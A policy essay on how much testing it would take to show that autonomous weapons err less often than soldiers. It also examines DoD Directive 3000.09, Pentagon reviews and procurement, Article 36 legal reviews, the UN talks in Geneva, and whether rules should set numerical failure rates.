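If soldiers err at a rate of pₕ = 0.001 and the weapon at p_w = 0.0005, the test requires n of about 20,000 decisions. Soldiers would average 20 errors in that many decisions, and the weapon passes if it makes 12 or fewer. A weapon that errs as often as soldiers would pass about 4% of the time, and one that errs half as often would pass about 79% of the time.

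Because nobody knows the soldiers' rate, the testers would have to measure that as well. Luck then affects both counts, and the number of decisions needed on each side is about

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × (pₕ + p_w) / (pₕ − p_w)²

This comes to about 37,000 decisions by soldiers and 37,000 by the weapon, nearly four times the total needed when the human rate is known.

| Weapon's errors per 10,000, if soldiers make 10 | Weapon trials, human rate known | Trials on each side, both rates measured |
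|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 144,000 | about 278,000 |
| 5 | about 20,000 | about 37,000 |
| 1 | about 4,500 | about 8,400 |

As with driverless cars, a large advantage takes far fewer trials to show than a small one. The number of trials also depends on how often soldiers err. If soldiers made one error in 10,000 decisions and the weapon made half as many, the test would need about 200,000 trials of the weapon if the soldiers' error rate were already known, or about 370,000 trials each of the weapon and the soldiers if it were not.

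With forty live trials of soldiers and forty of the weapon, testers could expect to detect only a very large difference in error rates, such as 25% for soldiers and 5% for the weapon.

### Unfair comparisons

A large sample does not make the comparison fair if the soldiers and the weapon have different missions. Suppose soldiers make two errors per 10,000 decisions in open water and 50 in a crowded strait, and a sixth of their decisions concern the strait, so their average is ten per 10,000. If commanders use the weapon only in open water and it makes five errors per 10,000, it will appear to err half as often as the soldiers, although it errs two and a half times as often as they do in open water.

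Shared responsibility can mislead analysts in another way. A crew and the machine it supervises might together make ten wrong attacks in 10,000 decisions. The machine recommends 40 wrong attacks, and the crew stops 36 of them but adds six of its own. An analyst might blame people for six errors and the machine for four, and conclude that the machine would do better alone, when it would make all 40 wrong attacks without the crew.

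Real errors are hard to attribute to people or equipment alone. In December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Seck (2025) reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that the Navy's investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Counting the shootdown as purely human error would raise the human baseline error rate and make any machine compared with it look better, even one built from the same equipment.

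Comparing average error rates can also miss large differences in risk. If soldiers make ten errors per 10,000 decisions and their errors are independent, a campaign of 10,000 decisions will almost never involve more than 25. Suppose a weapon makes no errors in 99% of such campaigns, but in the other 1% a shared flaw causes 500. The weapon averages five errors per campaign, half as many as the soldiers, yet a government that fears escalation might reasonably prefer the soldiers.

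Soldiers can also make the same error as one another, because they share training, orders and databases. The outdated entry for Minab, for example, could have misled many planners. But a crew is more likely than a set of copies of one program to include a member who notices something odd and hesitates.

### A fairer experiment

Testers could reduce these problems by giving soldiers and the weapon the same recorded scenes. They would draw the scenes from a stated operational profile, keep them secret from both sides beforehand, and have an independent team establish what each vessel really was. Soldiers would have the same equipment and time as in war. A third group could supervise the weapon, to test whether people and machine together do better than either alone.

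The testers would also have to count missed targets, because a weapon that never fires makes no wrong attacks, and a cautious crew can make fewer of them by letting warships escape. The fairest comparison is between the error rates of the weapon and the crew when both attack the same share of legitimate targets.

Getting 37,000 decisions from soldiers would be feasible. If each scene took five minutes, 370 soldiers could each judge 100 scenes in a little over eight hours. Finding 37,000 sufficiently different scenes would be much harder. If the scenes came from 370 flights with 100 vessels on each, and the weapon's results for vessels on the same flight had a correlation of 0.1, its 37,000 decisions would provide only as much information as about 3,400 independent ones.

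Testing the weapon and the soldiers on the same scenes makes the comparison fairer but may not greatly reduce the number of scenes needed. Only scenes in which one errs and the other does not help show which is better. If soldiers and the weapon err in entirely different scenes, the testers still need about 36,000 scenes. If four of the weapon's five errors per 10,000 scenes occur where the soldiers also err, fewer than 20,000 would be enough.

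Testers could reduce the number of trials much further by using only difficult scenes. If soldiers err in 10% of these and the weapon in 5%, about 340 independent decisions on each side would reveal the difference. An army could run this experiment in a few weeks, and it would provide much better evidence than anything now available. But it would show an advantage only in difficult scenes. The weapon might still make mistakes in easy scenes that no soldier would make there, so the testers should add a large sample of ordinary traffic.

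A simulator also can't reproduce the fear and exhaustion of battle, so soldiers could err less often in the test than they would in war. The recordings leave out an enemy trying to deceive the weapon. Testers could give separate teams equal time to find tricks against the soldiers and against the weapon, then repeat the comparison with those tricks included. An experiment with 37,000 independent decisions by the soldiers and as many by the weapon could detect a twofold advantage against the tricks the teams had found, but not against a countermeasure that an opponent was saving for war.

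## What do current rules ask developers to show?

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the U.S. Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. It requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected. It doesn't define how much confidence is sufficient, set an acceptable rate of failures such as attacks on the wrong target, or specify whether testers should count failures per shot, per hour or per object examined.

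### What the directive requires

The directive requires testers to try the weapon in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This is more demanding than a test against a fixed set of countermeasures, but testers can use only those they know about or can invent. The directive does not require them to list the ones they tried, although officials could use such a list to see which opponents the results cover.

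Developers must also "minimize the probability and consequences of failures". According to the glossary, this means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. It does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never attacking. But the glossary doesn't define an acceptable level, and the general safety standard the directive refers to leaves each program to choose its own numbers.

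One clause of the directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. The directive contains no such thresholds and sets no deadline for them.

Officials could therefore draw different conclusions from the same test results and each claim to be following the directive. Suppose a missile completes forty shots without a wrong attack. An official who requires 95% confidence can rule out failure rates above 7.2%, one who requires 80% can rule out rates above 3.9%, and one who requires only 50% can rule out rates above 1.7%. Officials could differ far more over the acceptable rate, since one might tolerate a wrong attack in every hundred shots and another only one in a million.

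Other requirements concern what happens after a fault appears. Testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms, and its owner must watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more testing. These measures could give an opponent less time to exploit a newly discovered flaw, but they don't show how often the weapon will fail before anyone discovers the flaw.

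### Who decides what is sufficient?

The directive gives no number, so the standard depends on the people who apply it. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, environment or "expected adversarial countermeasures" change substantially. A countermeasure that nobody expects therefore cannot trigger a review until an opponent reveals it.

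Some weapons are exempt from this senior review but must still be tested. One exemption covers weapons that defend a crewed ship or a base against sudden or massed attacks, if they attack only equipment and an operator can stop them. Phalanx and Patriot appear to fit that description, though Patriot's errors in 2003 show that such weapons can still kill friendly pilots. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

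Outsiders can't tell how strictly the reviewers judge the evidence. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

For major programs, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) also judges whether the testing gives sufficient confidence. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size, saying some of its work was redundant. Judging whether a few dozen varied tests are "sufficient" takes more time and expertise than checking whether a program fired 2,995 shots without an error, which even a small office could do quickly.

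GAO examined ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including weapons and tools that identify targets, and published its review on 14 October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* describes the results. Four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Those principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project in use.

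The directive requires a monitoring plan before an autonomous weapon is fielded. These answers do not show that anyone broke that rule, because some of the ten projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which may be a sign of careful work. The staffing shortage is more worrying, because the division that helps teach the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to address the shortage but had not done so by 22 October.

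### A directive under revision

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets. The document is not public, but Bloomberg News reviewed it for a story that NDTV carried. A new chapter describes future systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it, and suggests that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

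At a Senate hearing in May, Under Secretary Emil Michael agreed that the policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", according to Military Times. He cited new capabilities, what adversaries might do and lessons from the war with Iran. Michael holds the research and engineering post responsible for the missing thresholds. He told the senators that autonomous weapons would carry different levels of risk, and that policy would have to account for them.

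The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised text appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued one.

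A yearly review would suit software that changes quickly, but three months is a short time to write a testing standard. In a letter about the rewrite, Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that adversaries might deliberately trigger incidents involving hastily fielded weapons, because a serious incident could lead another country to restrict American bases or overflights. An opponent could therefore gain more from making a weapon attack the wrong target than from making it miss.

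Some commanders have described stricter requirements than the directive does. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads American special forces, as saying people must be confident AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". Taken literally, "only" means a failure rate of zero, which no number of trials can establish.

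### Buying what performs well

The Pentagon also plans to buy many more autonomous weapons. It asked for $55 billion for its autonomous warfare group in fiscal year 2027, up from $225 million the year before, according to Military Times. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

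"Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut," the officials setting up the command wrote in a letter of 19 October, according to MeriTalk. They also promised not to declare any system ready "on paper". This approach is a good way to find weapons that work, but it can favour a weapon that makes more catastrophic errors.

Suppose two missiles compete in an exercise, with 100 shots each. The first hits its target 80% of the time and attacks the wrong target once in 1,000 shots. The second hits 70% of the time and attacks the wrong target once in 100,000 shots. The first missile will score more hits about 94% of the time, and it has a 90% chance of finishing without a wrong attack. If the army then buys and fires 100,000 of the first missile, it should expect 100 wrong attacks, compared with one if it had chosen the second.

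The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints the Pentagon's summary of an October 2026 memo on weapons that defend against drones. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk and reuse earlier test data where they can. An official who refuses a request to use such a weapon must document the reasons and send them to a task force. The summary mentions no matching duty for an official who approves a request.

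Reusing test data saves time and is reasonable if the weapon and its surroundings are the same. The memo allows a service to skip a repeated safety review only for the same system, configuration and use, and only if no material change creates a new risk. It explicitly does not authorise compromises to safety. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so some of the terms may have changed.

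### Legal reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to review new weapons and determine whether international law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 also requires legal reviews.

A reviewer asks whether any treaty bans the weapon, and whether its user can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects as the law requires. The answers may depend on where the weapon is used. For example, a missile might be lawful over open sea but not in a strait full of ferries.

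Reliability matters because a weapon that strikes at random cannot be directed at a target. A 2006 guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) advises reviewers to consider the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, including failure rates. For an artillery shell, testers can measure how widely the shots scatter. For an autonomous missile, the reviewer also needs to know how often the software chooses the wrong target, and the testers may have only forty shots without an error, which gives an upper bound of 7.2% on the error rate at 95% confidence.

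Article 36 does not specify how accurate a weapon must be. A missile that chose the right target in 93 of every 100 shots could clearly be directed at military targets, so a reviewer might find it lawful, at least in some waters. A finding that a weapon is lawful is therefore not evidence that its catastrophic errors are rare.

Reviews also concern the weapon's normal or expected use, and reviewers don't have to foresee every possible misuse. States don't have to publish their reviews, so other governments cannot check what evidence a reviewer accepted. The counter-drone memo says reviewers should generally finish a legal review within ten days of receiving the necessary information, which gives them time to read a test report but not to wait for further trials.

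In 2026, Anthropic, an AI company whose tools the Pentagon uses, had a public dispute with the Pentagon over fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for them, according to NDTV, and wanted its contract to rule out that use. AP reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on any use the Pentagon deemed lawful, and that Anthropic sued after the government moved against the company. A contract that allows any use the Pentagon deems lawful could permit weapons whose failure rate nobody has bounded.

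### The talks in Geneva

The United Nations talks have produced principles about testing but no standard of proof. The guiding principles that states agreed on in 2019 include making risk assessment part of a weapon's design, development, testing and deployment. In 2023 the expert group agreed that, where the law requires it, states should limit the types of target a weapon can attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Engineers can certify some of these limits without knowing how often the recognition software makes mistakes.

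The ICRC wants to go further and ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The ICRC argues that people who cannot predict a weapon's effects will struggle to obey the rules that protect civilians.

A missile could be called "unpredictable" because a commander cannot foresee how it will treat a particular ferry, or because the commander does not know how often it attacks ferries in general. A coin toss is unpredictable only in the first sense. A ban based on the first meaning might cover most weapons that use neural networks, while one based on the second would require states to agree on how well a rate must be known. Any rule would also have to account for opponents, since a missile that is predictable in peacetime may become unpredictable when they try to deceive it.

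At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument that may or may not be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" and that the conference settled on "develop".

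### A treaty that gives a number

The same convention already sets numerical failure limits for another weapon, anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance by artillery or aircraft. Under Amended Protocol II, which states adopted in 1996, no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that makes it stop working, typically a battery that runs down. With both features, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still function after 120 days.

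This rule specifies the failure, the exposure unit (one activated mine), the time and the permitted rate, but not a confidence level. To support the first limit at 95% confidence, testers would need to test 29 mines and have all of them destroy themselves. To support the second at the same confidence, they would need to test 2,995 mines and have none still function after 120 days.

Developers could save effort by testing the backup separately from the self-destruct feature. If 10% of mines fail to destroy themselves and the backup independently fails in 1% of cases, both features fail in one mine in 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that the backup's failure rate is below 1%, developers would need to test 299 mines with the self-destruct feature switched off and see no failures. The shortcut doesn't work if one cause, such as a crushed casing, can disable both features.

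The 10% limit is lenient. Clearance figures suggest that mines used in the 1991 Gulf War had a failure rate of 1.7%, and even five times that rate would have met the limit. The treaty requires mines to be "designed and constructed" to achieve the rates, so a state can point to design evidence as well as tests. States could postpone compliance for up to nine years for older mines.

A failure limit is easier to apply to mines than to autonomous weapons. Mines are cheap, so testers can lay thousands of them, and they can easily tell whether each one still works. An enemy also has little opportunity to make a mine's clock fail. Directive 3000.09 does not cover mines.

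### Should the rules set a failure rate?

People who oppose a numerical limit can point out that any limit loose enough to prove by testing would be too weak. Proving a limit of one wrong attack in 100 shots would take 299 test shots without a wrong attack, which would cost about $1.5 billion for the US Navy's LRASM and $65 million for the cheaper FAMM. At that error rate, an army that fired a thousand missiles would still make about ten wrong attacks. Proving a limit of one in 10,000 would take a hundred times as many shots, and neither set of tests would show how the weapon would respond to a countermeasure that an enemy had kept hidden.

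A limit could also keep useful weapons out of service, since even a missile twice as safe as required would usually fail a test that allowed no errors. Meanwhile, soldiers would have to use older weapons that might make more mistakes, or face an enemy with no such rule. According to KJZZ, Hegseth has argued that moving too slowly on military AI is more dangerous than the effects of "imperfect alignment". He may be right about a weapon that defends a base under daily attack, but his argument is less convincing for one that could sink a neutral ship and widen a war.

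The Pentagon has already tried a numerical limit on cluster munitions. Under a 2008 policy, after 2018 American forces would stop using any that left more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded. In November 2017, with too few compliant replacements available, the department dropped the deadline and kept the older weapons. Opponents of numerical limits can cite this as a case in which a limit would have deprived commanders of weapons they wanted. But because the target was a number, Congress and the public could see that the department had missed it, which nobody could have shown if the policy had only required "sufficient" reliability.

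The main argument for a numerical standard is that if the rules require only rigorous testing, a developer can fire forty shots or forty thousand and call either program rigorous. An official who wants more trials has no figure to cite against a commander who wants the weapon next month. Critics also can't show that a weapon fell short, particularly when the reviews are secret. Directive 3000.09 acknowledges part of this problem by calling for minimum thresholds, but it doesn't set any.

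A number could still mislead people if developers chose a flattering exposure unit or tested mainly in easy conditions.

The rules could instead require developers to report a bound but not to meet a fixed one. Before signing, the senior officials would see the number of trials, the exposure unit, the conditions, the countermeasures tried and the highest failure rate that the results do not rule out. They could still approve a missile with a bound of 7.2% if the need was great enough. Reporting the bound would take little extra work because the testers already have the data. It would not stop officials from accepting a bad weapon, but they would have to sign a document that stated the bound.
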